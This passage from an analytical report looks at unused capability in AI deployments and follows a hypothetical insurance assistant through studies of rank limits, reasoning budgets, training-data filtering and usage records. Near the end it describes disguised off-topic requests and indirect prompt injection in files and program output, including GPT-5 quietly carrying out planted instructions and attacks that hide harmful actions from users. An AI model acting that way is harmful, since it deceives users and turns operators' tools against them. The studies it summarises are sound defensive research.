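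The models had also been trained on these tasks at low rank, so the results show how little rank a model can learn to do them with. A model without that training might need more.

### Suppressing chosen subjects

A restriction that removed one ability and left the others alone would be more useful for measuring headroom. Rauba and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They lowered the rank of one matrix at a time and measured accuracy on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Many of the reductions barely changed accuracy, and a few lowered it much more in some subjects than in others.

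A search program then combined cuts, scoring each combination by

(average accuracy on subjects to keep) − 2 × (average accuracy on subjects to suppress) − penalties

The penalty is 100 times any loss beyond one percentage point in a subject meant to be preserved. Cutting chemistry from 50% to 20% would add 0.6, while a three-point loss in physics would subtract 2, so the penalty strongly favors combinations that do little damage to other subjects. The program found some combinations that suppressed chemistry alone and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology. Rauba and colleagues say in one place that there was no loss in the other subjects, and in another that the loss was limited.

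The separation could be less clean than it looks, for two reasons. First, the program tried many combinations and kept the best, so some of the selectivity could be luck that would disappear on new questions. Second, the program protects only the subjects on its list. If Eva's operator used this method to suppress chemistry, the list would have to include reading policy clauses and producing quotes, or the search could damage those skills without penalty.

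Rauba and colleagues also checked whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They instructed Pythia-1B to refuse bracket questions and write a poem about the moon instead. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's answers were close to chance, but a linear probe, a simple program trained to read the model's internal activity, still recovered the right answer almost as often as the model normally gave it. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe failed too. This is good evidence that a refusal leaves the ability in place and that a very low rank does something different. But the test restricted the whole model on a bracket task, so it does not show that a few local cuts removed the chemistry knowledge from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

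Rauba and colleagues write in one passage that repeated querying and prompt search cannot bring back a suppressed capability unless the rank goes up, but when stating their limitations they accept that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover it, and that they do not yet know how far. The second position fits the evidence better, because a failed probe shows only that one simple method could not read the answer. They also call average rank a proxy and say that the method does not guarantee safety on its own.

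The study is also limited by model size, since its largest models have about a billion parameters, while the frontier-class Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Raising the rank whenever the model is unsure is another problem. A difficult chemistry question would make the model unsure, so the allocator would grant more capability for the request that the operator wanted to restrict. A fixed limit for each user would avoid this but would cause some hard, legitimate requests to fail.

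### Reasoning effort as a dial

Eva's operator cannot change the weights of Claude Opus 5.5 but can lower its effort setting. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A limit on those steps, called a thinking budget, restricts the model without retraining it.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares models that judge other models' answers, with reasoning switched on and off. The results fall into the same four groups as a substitution test:

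| Type of item | Right in both modes | Right only with reasoning | Right only without | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Hard chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |

On ordinary chat, the judges were right 95.3% of the time without reasoning and 96.1% with it, so they did not need the ability to reason at length to meet a minimum accuracy of 95%. On reasoning items, switching that ability off lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 81.6%, so they needed it to meet the same minimum. On hard chat, neither mode came near 95%.

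The split is similar in mathematics. *Think How to Think* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained to reason at length, which wrote roughly four times as much on both easy and hard problems. The long-reasoning version's accuracy was 5.3% higher on the easy set and 22.4% higher on the hard one. Qwen2.5-7B also solved 89.9% of the easy problems that the long-reasoning version solved. The two models were trained differently, so the gains do not come from the length of reasoning alone.

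*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied the token budget and sorted the MATH-500 problems by difficulty. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. An operator who gave every problem 7,500 tokens would give the easiest ones about 7.5 times their best budget.

Part of that excess is wasted money rather than surplus capability, and past a certain point extra reasoning makes the answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly prompted a model to keep thinking. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. If a task required 80% accuracy, the model would pass at 385 tokens and fail at 15,980. In a restriction test that starts from the maximum setting, accuracy can therefore rise as the operator reduces the model's reasoning, and the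 operator can find the lowest adequate setting only by testing the whole range.

Forcing a model to continue could itself cause the decline. *When More Thinking Hurts* checks this with answers that were long without forcing. Their accuracy fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000, similar to the decline in forced answers. But models tend to write more on harder problems, which would lower accuracy at greater lengths even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

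Shortening the reasoning on every request risks lowering accuracy on the hard ones. *When2Think* (2026) reports that two methods for shortening reasoning, LC-R1 and AdaptThink, lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition mathematics test, by 10.0 and 1.3 points respectively. The test has only 30 problems, so LC-R1's loss is about three problems, which would worry an operator. AdaptThink's loss is less than half a problem and could easily be noise.

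Results from mathematics may not apply to customer support. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the two simpler benchmarks, and slow thinking hurt performance on more complex tasks, where the mathematics results suggest it would help most. Understanding a confused customer may be more like these tests than like competition problems.

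Reasoning effort also has little effect on what a model knows. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) finds that reasoning provides negligible benefits for recalling facts. If Eva's operator chose the lowest effort setting and coverage did not fall, that would show that Eva can do more reasoning than its tasks need, but Eva would still have nearly all of its virology knowledge.

The same study finds that, on simple reasoning tasks, thinking helps most in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, which need the written steps to reach a standard that larger models can reach without them. On complex problems, *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) finds that a much smaller reasoning model can beat a non-reasoning model of any size. Eva's operator therefore cannot test model size and effort separately and then combine the results. The small model at high effort and the large model at low effort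 might each meet the floor, but the small model at low effort could still miss it.

### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also remove an ability before release by leaving out the material that teaches it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 whose weights anyone can download.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed. Moonshot traced this to security content in its general training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model learns from trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, although that depends on whether the security exercises count as such training.

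Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

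The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved the released model from ahead of DeepSeek's to behind it. But the extra training had raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Percentages understate changes near the top of a scale, so converting the scores with the logistic curve used earlier for ability gives a fairer comparison. On that scale, the removal reversed about 27% of the gain.

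Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at ordinary coding. In the launch post on its Kimi site, Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from Kimi K3's 55.95%. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also placed the model above GPT-6 Astra on its general index.

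Those scores do not show that removing the security material left the model's coding ability unharmed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had much more training than Kimi K3, which could have raised its coding score by more than the removal lowered it. To measure any loss of coding ability, Moonshot would have to compare the coding scores of the same two versions that it compared on hacking.

The released model still has considerable hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which testers measure attacks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The cut clearly left more hacking ability than someone who only wants a coding assistant needs, though whether a cut of this size makes misuse less likely is a separate question.

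### A cleaner removal in smaller models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed an ability much more thoroughly. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters so that the models did not learn from those tokens.

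Filtering single tokens removes text that a filter on whole documents would miss. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that sometimes quoted a French sentence. Researchers could still get basic French from it.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Their written answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's, while their answers to ordinary instructions did not get much worse. An unfiltered model could have matched their predictions of medical text with 1/7,000 of the training computation. It would have needed about 1/30 to match models trained with whole documents filtered out.

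Exam scores can miss small losses, though, particularly in models this weak. Rathi and Radford also measured how well models predicted biology papers. Stricter filtering of medical text made these predictions worse, whether it removed tokens or whole documents, but removing tokens did less damage for the same loss in medicine.

Unlearning, which removes an ability after training, has a worse record. Rathi and Radford cite a series of studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning restored the ability. Their own filtered models were ten times as resistant to such fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, aiming to keep general knowledge comparable. By Rathi and Radford's account, its 6.9-billion-parameter model was also ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after training.

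### How cleanly abilities separate

The experiments removed almost all of the medical ability but hardly any of the hacking ability. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Rathi and Radford filtered the training data from the start, while Moonshot began with Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Rathi and Radford attribute the failures of unlearning to the extreme difficulty of removing an ability once a model has it, and that explanation applies here too.

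The kind of ability probably matters too. The medical exams mostly test knowledge, and a model that has never read about a drug cannot work out its side effects. Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint, so much of the work is reading code, forming a theory about a fault and trying again, which any good programmer does. Removing security material takes away specialist knowledge but leaves those skills. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would apply the same filter, from the start of training, to one ability based on facts and another based on general skills.

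If the explanation is right, a developer could remove some of Eva's surplus much more easily than the rest. Virology has little to do with insurance, so a filter that removed it could damage neighbouring parts of biology without affecting quotes or policy clauses. Surplus reasoning is harder to remove, because Eva needs some reasoning to decide whether a policy covers a borrowed car, and a filter by subject can't remove only the reasoning beyond what this requires. A lower effort setting can remove the excess approximately, but anyone who controls the setting can raise it again.

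Filtering also imposes the same choice on every customer. The medical knowledge that an insurer doesn't need is what a hospital is paying for, and few operators could afford to train their own frontier model. A restriction that an operator can set for each deployment, like the one Rauba and colleagues tried on small models, is attractive because it avoids both problems. The operator would still have to list the abilities to keep, which requires knowing what people actually ask the model to do. Leaving out an ability could break requests that come up once in a thousand.

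## What records of real use show

AI companies and the marketplaces that resell access to their models record what people ask for, how long they let a model work, which model they choose and what they spend. These records cover millions of real tasks, but most of the choices in them have several possible causes. Someone may pick a strong model because the task needs it, because it was the default, or because their employer pays the bill.

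### How long people let a coding agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes the best-known claim that models can do more than people let them do. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

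Anthropic infers a deployment overhang from these records, partly because the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas growth driven purely by better models should have jumped with each release. If the growth came instead from users gradually giving existing models more freedom, those models could have worked for longer all along. Anthropic also found that, from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

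The smooth growth is decent evidence that new models were not the only cause. But Anthropic lists improvements to Claude Code among the other possible causes, and any growth that came from those improvements could not have happened earlier. The staff figures are weaker evidence, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during those months, and a better model could explain both changes.

Anthropic compares its figures with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the users with the longest turns draw on only a seventh of the model's autonomy. METR tests models with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in Claude Code the model pauses for feedback and users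 interrupt it. METR's five hours is also the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time Claude ran. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns would be about as long as you would expect from METR's result.

It is safer not to draw conclusions from the two measures together. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across them, although its main text concludes that together they suggest people grant models less latitude than the models can handle.

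The 45-second median is even less informative, because a small request may need only 45 seconds of work. Claude also often stops for reasons that more autonomy would not remove. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%.

Changes in users' behaviour are better evidence of an overhang. By default, people have to approve each of Claude Code's actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they seem to be supervising differently rather than giving up supervision. Newcomers have access to the same models, which suggests that inexperience and default settings limit how much autonomy they allow. However, people who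 reach 750 sessions may do different work from those who stop at 50, which could explain part of the difference.

The user's knowledge matters as well. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and an expert's set off 12. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the family of model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert therefore account for an increase of about 41%, while the raw gap is 140%, so much of the gap comes from other differences between the sessions. Even so, two companies with the same model could use different amounts of its capability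 because one company's staff know better what to ask for.

### Which model people choose

A longer turn uses more of a model's autonomy, but it does not show whether a smaller model could have done the work. Records of which model people chose come closer to showing this. In the March edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) reports these choices for a sample of conversations from February. At the time, Anthropic offered Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, with Opus the most capable. People with paid accounts on Claude.ai, the consumer app, could use all three, and Opus accounted for 51% of their use. The share was 55% for computing tasks and 45% for educational ones.

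Anthropic interprets this result as people matching the model to the task, but it also offers other explanations. Sonnet was the default, and technical users may be more likely to notice the difference between the models and switch. Opus also uses up an account's allowance faster, and students may be more careful with theirs. Even if matching explains the whole ten-point difference, the matching is weak. The records don't show whether almost half of educational tasks needed the strongest model or many people left Opus on for work that Sonnet could have done.

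Anthropic also compared model choice with pay. It matched each conversation to a task in a US catalogue of occupations and took the average hourly wage of people who do that task. For each extra $10 an hour, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the API. Moving from a $20-an-hour task to a $70 one therefore adds only 7.5 points on Claude.ai and 14 on the API. Developers who use the API pay for each token and often run the same job thousands of times, so they have more reason to choose a model carefully.

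Some of the Claude.ai slope may come from differences in who pays for an account. In the comparison by occupation, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors'. Both figures are well below the 51% average for paid accounts, so the comparison probably includes free accounts, which had access to only some of the three model classes. If higher-paid people are more likely to subscribe, Opus's share would rise with wages even if no subscriber chose a model to suit the task.

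Wages are also a poor measure of how difficult a task is for a model. They depend on how scarce a skill is, how much responsibility a job carries and who may legally do it. Every task gets the average wage of its occupation, so renaming a variable counts the same as designing a database if software developers do both. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) lists pharmacists at $68 an hour and statistical assistants at $24, but work conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Overall, though, conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Wages can help compare large groups of tasks, but they are too crude for a single deployment. Customer service is modestly paid, yet GPT-5 failed about three in ten tasks on τ²-Bench, the test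 closest to Eva's work.

In the June report, Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic does not limit the 10% figure to paid accounts, so it does not show that subscribers stopped using Opus after February. The difference between products suggests that the product someone opens influences the choice of model more than the value of the task does.

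Demand changes over time too. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use, and the average wage attached to a task fell from $49.30 to $47.90, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions and coding moved to the API. Anthropic's models also got stronger over those months, so average headroom on Claude.ai probably rose. In Claude Code, by contrast, the estimated value of an average session rose by 27% between October and April. An operator would need to measure headroom again whenever the users or their tasks changed, even if the model stayed the same.

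### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the term as the distance between the abilities of AI tools and the use that a typical person makes of them. That sounds much like capability headroom, but OpenAI measures something else. It counts reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer, and calls the total "thinking capabilities". It then compares groups of people who subscribe to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month:

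| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per user | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile user and median user | 7 times as many | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical user | 15 times | More than 5 times |
| Leading and lagging countries | 3 times | Not given |

Dividing seven by three suggests that heavy users send a little over twice as many messages as the median user. Much of the sevenfold gap may therefore come from using ChatGPT more often, which does not show how demanding the questions are.

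The larger problem is that the measure compares users with each other, not with the model's limits. If every subscriber asked only for recipes, the ratio between heavy and typical users would be close to one, and the measure would show almost no overhang even though most of the model's capability was unused. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its proxy does not measure the true ceiling of AI tools. Reasoning tokens are closer to a measure of how demanding tasks are, since models usually reason for longer about harder questions. But they measure this only roughly, because models also produce reasoning that doesn't improve the answer.

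The comparison between countries has another weakness. Average use of reasoning is highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, but OpenAI points out that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who subscribe there may be unusually heavy users.

OpenAI's figures on feature use are more direct. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 19% have never tried data analysis, 14% have never tried reasoning and 12% have never tried search, although their employers pay for these features. But OpenAI does not report how many of these people have work that calls for data analysis, so the figures don't show whether those who haven't tried it are missing a useful feature or don't need it.

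heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, objected that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as a sign of productivity, and that greater use would primarily benefit OpenAI. The company makes the connection itself in *AI for human agency*, where it says that seven times more thinking means seven times more computing power. Its commercial interest does not make the figures wrong, but it does affect the remedy. OpenAI wants to close the gap by getting people to bring harder tasks to the same model. Eva's operator could also close it by giving the same tasks to a smaller model.

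### What developers buy

Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they pick, but developers pay for every token on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers about 400 models through one connection. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) collected OpenRouter's daily token volumes for about six weeks from early August. Roughly 80% of tokens went through models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went through models that cost $5 or more.

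These shares depend heavily on which price is used. Providers charge separately for the input tokens a model reads and the output tokens it writes, and output nearly always costs more. When Selland sorted the same traffic by output price, the share under $1 fell to 57% and the share at $5 or more rose to 10.5%.

Counting tokens also gives agents far more weight than people. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents sent 79% of the tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests. An agent typically resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens and the average human request about 3,500, so one agent request counted as much as about 25 human ones. Coverage and headroom are shares of requests, so token shares are a bad substitute for them. A business like Eva's, with many short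 questions, would add very little to OpenRouter's token totals.

The same report shows a rapid move to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. On another platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, they processed 56% of tokens in August, according to Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

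Open-weight models are usually cheaper, but they are not always much weaker. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, so a developer who switched from Claude to Kimi would have given up little hacking ability. The move to open weights is weak evidence that developers have learned they need less capability, because some of them may have found similar capability at a lower price.

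Closed models account for about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter but still nearly three-quarters of the spending, so their average token costs roughly eight to ten times as much as an open model's. Developers could switch by changing one setting, so those who pay more presumably think closed models are worth the extra money, at least for those tasks, though they may not have checked.

### Price, speed and habit

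Changes in price can look like changes in what buyers need. Selland found that weekly volume in the $5-and-up band fell by 34% while the whole market grew by 68%. Price cuts to one model more than account for the decline, which at first looked like customers abandoning capability they did not need. One company cut the model's price from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2, which moved 1.64 trillion weekly tokens into a cheaper band. The $5-and-up band's total decline was 1.53 trillion. With that model's price held at its starting level, the band's volume rose by 2%.

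Usage of other expensive models seemed to drop to zero because OpenRouter lists only its top 50 models individually and combines the rest. Four models left the list during the six weeks, and their successors arrived with almost the same volume.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same model at different prices, which holds capability fixed and helps isolate the effect of price. When one host cut its price by 1%, its volume rose by slightly more than 1%. Price also affects how much work people do with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that in the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% while spending stayed flat. Some of those extra tokens probably went to work that nobody would have paid for at the old price, rather than work moved from a stronger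 model.

In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Buyers of closed models were paying for something the benchmarks did not measure, which could have been ability on their own tasks, reliability, or habit and trust in a familiar supplier.

Many firms also do not choose a model for each task. In any given month, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their traffic to one of them. If a firm picks its main model for its hardest job, its easy jobs run on that model too. This is probably a major source of surplus capability, but the records don't show which jobs are easy.

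Speed gets less attention in these studies but also influences behaviour. Of the reasons people gave for interrupting Claude Code, 17% were that it was slow, stuck or doing too much. An operator might choose a small model for live chat because customers dislike waiting, even if a larger one gives better answers.

Businesses are increasingly handing these choices to routers. Mills (2026) reports in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, and that Meta is said to be working on a rival called Switchboard, which could reduce Meta's AI costs. The spread of routers suggests that firms expect cheaper models to be good enough for some requests, but firms also have other reasons to adopt routers. Mills describes customers who want to keep their data away from the frontier labs, and routers let a company set its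 own priorities among cost, speed, performance and trusted suppliers. OpenRouter also directs requests between companies that host the same model, which cuts cost or delay without changing the model's capability.

The best evidence in this market that weaker models are sufficient for some tasks comes from comparing types of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. Both groups face the same prices, so low prices alone cannot explain why only one of them chooses weak models. On both OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the best available. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the frontier's extra intelligence does not appear to justify its price. That is a judgement about value, and it does not establish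 that the cheaper answers were good enough. A company that earns little from each role-play message might choose a weak model even if its users would notice the difference.

### Whether the frontier is overshooting

The business scholar Clayton Christensen used "overshooting" to describe a market in which the leading products improve faster than most customers can put the improvements to use. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*, also by Selland, explains how this happens. Leading companies keep adding performance for their most demanding and profitable customers. Their products become too capable, complex and expensive for everyday use, and rivals enter the market with simpler ones. The simpler products remain less capable than the leaders' but become good enough, and buyers begin to choose on price or convenience.

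Overshooting is like capability headroom across a whole market, but it also requires customers to stop paying for improvements. A market can have plenty of headroom without overshooting if buyers keep paying for the best model out of caution.

Selland's data only partly fit the theory. The most expensive band kept its volume after adjustment for the price cut, and the shift to cheap models came from the middle of the price range. Selland thinks this looks more like ordinary price competition than customers losing interest in the frontier. But the market was growing fast, so the band's adjusted share still fell from 6.1% to about 3.7% in five weeks, and nearly all the growth went to cheaper models. Five weeks is a short period, and the new work may have been different from the old.

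Selland concludes that consumption data cannot yet settle the question, because they record the capability buyers chose, not the capability they required. Selland proposes a substitution test, in which real business tasks, such as extracting fields from documents, are each run on progressively cheaper models and judged against a standard published in advance.

### Requests with only one recorded answer

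A normal usage record contains only the answer from the model that handled the request. Suppose Eva's operator lets staff choose between two models for 1,000 requests. They send 600 to the small model, which handles 540 acceptably, and 400 to the large one, which handles 360. Each model succeeds on 90% of the requests it receives. But the small model might have failed on all of the other 400 requests or succeeded on all of them. Its coverage of the full 1,000 could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and the operator cannot tell whether it meets a 90% floor.

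Staff may have sent the small model the easy requests, so the equal success rates don't show that it is a perfect substitute. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, but the operator could narrow it by assigning some requests at random. If Eva gets 10,000 requests a week and a random 1,000 go to the small model, a measured success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Any extra failures would hurt customers, so the operator might want staff to check the small model's answers to these 1,000 requests before sending them.

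Published summaries omit even more information than the records behind them. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out groups of tasks that too few customers perform, which can remove the rare, difficult requests that determine whether a weaker model would be adequate. Anthropic also cannot see whether anyone used the code Claude wrote.

Random assignment does not help with requests that nobody sends. Some people never ask for a data analysis because they don't know the model can do one, and others gave up on a kind of request after it went badly. Anthropic notes that its comparison of experienced and new users has this problem, because it leaves out people who signed up a year earlier and then left. Eva's transcripts could have the same gap. A customer who gets a poor answer about a borrowed car may phone the insurer the next time. If enough customers do that, policy questions disappear from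 the transcripts, the remaining requests are easier, and Eva appears to have more headroom.

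## Evidence on whether surplus capability adds risk

Suppose Eva's operator has established that the insurance assistant's model has far more ability than customers ever use. Whether this makes Eva more dangerous is a separate question. The argument that it does rests on four premises about some ability k, such as virology or hacking:

1. The deployment's tasks do not use k.
2. A user, an attacker or the model acting on its own initiative can still reach k.
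3. Reaching k can do harm that the sufficient model could not do.
4. Removing k would cost the deployment nothing.

Task ratings, substitution tests and usage records provide evidence on the first premise, and the fourth is about lost benefits rather than harm. The second and third are about danger, and one can be true without the other. For example, a strong model may be harder to misdirect than a weak one but do far more damage once someone succeeds.

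### An experiment that varies only the model

The ideal experiment would run one deployment on two models, the large one in use and the sufficient one, with the same requests, instructions, tools and permissions. Researchers would first confirm that both models meet the quality floor, because a model that fails at most tasks also fails to carry out an attacker's orders. They would then send both ordinary requests, off-topic requests and attacks, let the attackers adapt to each model, and record how often something went wrong and how much harm it did.

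The experiment would need about 600 attacks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% failure rate and a 2% one at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The studies published in 2025 and 2026 each do part of this experiment. Most compare whatever models were available, without checking which would be good enough for the job.

### Off-topic requests from users

The simplest way to reach an unused ability is to ask for it. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave each model 21 narrow jobs, such as helping a bank's customers, with instructions on what to answer and what to refuse. They then asked 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first plainly and then reworded to look like part of the job. These are the results for six closed models:

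| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Unused abilities stay reachable in some models, since GPT-5 accepted more than a third of the disguised questions. But Google's and Anthropic's large models stayed on task better than their small ones. GPT-4o mini refused more disguised questions than GPT-5, but it also refused about a third of legitimate requests, so few operators would accept it. The small OpenAI and Anthropic models are also older than the large ones, so the differences in the table could be due to size, age or both.

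The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Lei and colleagues added a line to each request telling the model to go back to its instructions, Llama-3.3 70B refused 85.4% of the disguised questions, up from 4.2%.

A model that answers harmless exam questions might still refuse to explain how to grow a virus. *SSP-Bench* (2026) covers harmful requests, and the two larger models it tested in Google's Gemma-3 family gave unsafe answers more often than the two smaller ones. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models sometimes opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. This is evidence for the second premise, but it comes from one family of small open models.

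### Prompt injection

An attacker can give a model instructions without access to the chat window by hiding them in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a file. This is called indirect prompt injection. The model may then follow those instructions using the tools its operator gave it.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closest to the ideal experiment in *INFUSE*. They ran 19 models in the same agent program, on the same 40 computing tasks, with a command line as the only tool. They planted 56 kinds of attack in files, settings and program output, which gave 26,220 attacked runs with no defences. A language model judged each run, and automatic checks looked for traces such as stolen files or changed passwords.

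| Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded (judge) | Attacks that succeeded (automatic checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

The risk was three times as high with GPT-5 as with GPT-5-Nano, but this does not show that surplus capability triples the risk, because GPT-5-Nano completed just 26 of the 40 tasks and so would not be sufficient for this work. Three models in the study would meet a 90% completion floor, and the most vulnerable of them is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light model that Google sells for cheap, fast work. An operator who switched from GPT-5 to that model to reduce surplus capability would probably have made successful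 attacks more common. The comparison is not exact, because the Gemini model faced 599 attacks and the GPT-5 models faced 1,599 each.

GPT-5's result suggests one way competence could increase vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate step in its task and carried them out along with the rest. It completed 94.3% of its tasks while under attack, so the user would usually have seen a finished task and no sign of trouble.

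Across models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, was −0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The accompanying plot also leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 3.2%, but a spending cap cut many of its runs short, so this result isn't evidence that strong models are safer either.

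Tests that use fixed attacks can underestimate the danger, since real attackers change tactics when an attack fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer. The organisers hid the models' names so participants could not single out a famous one.

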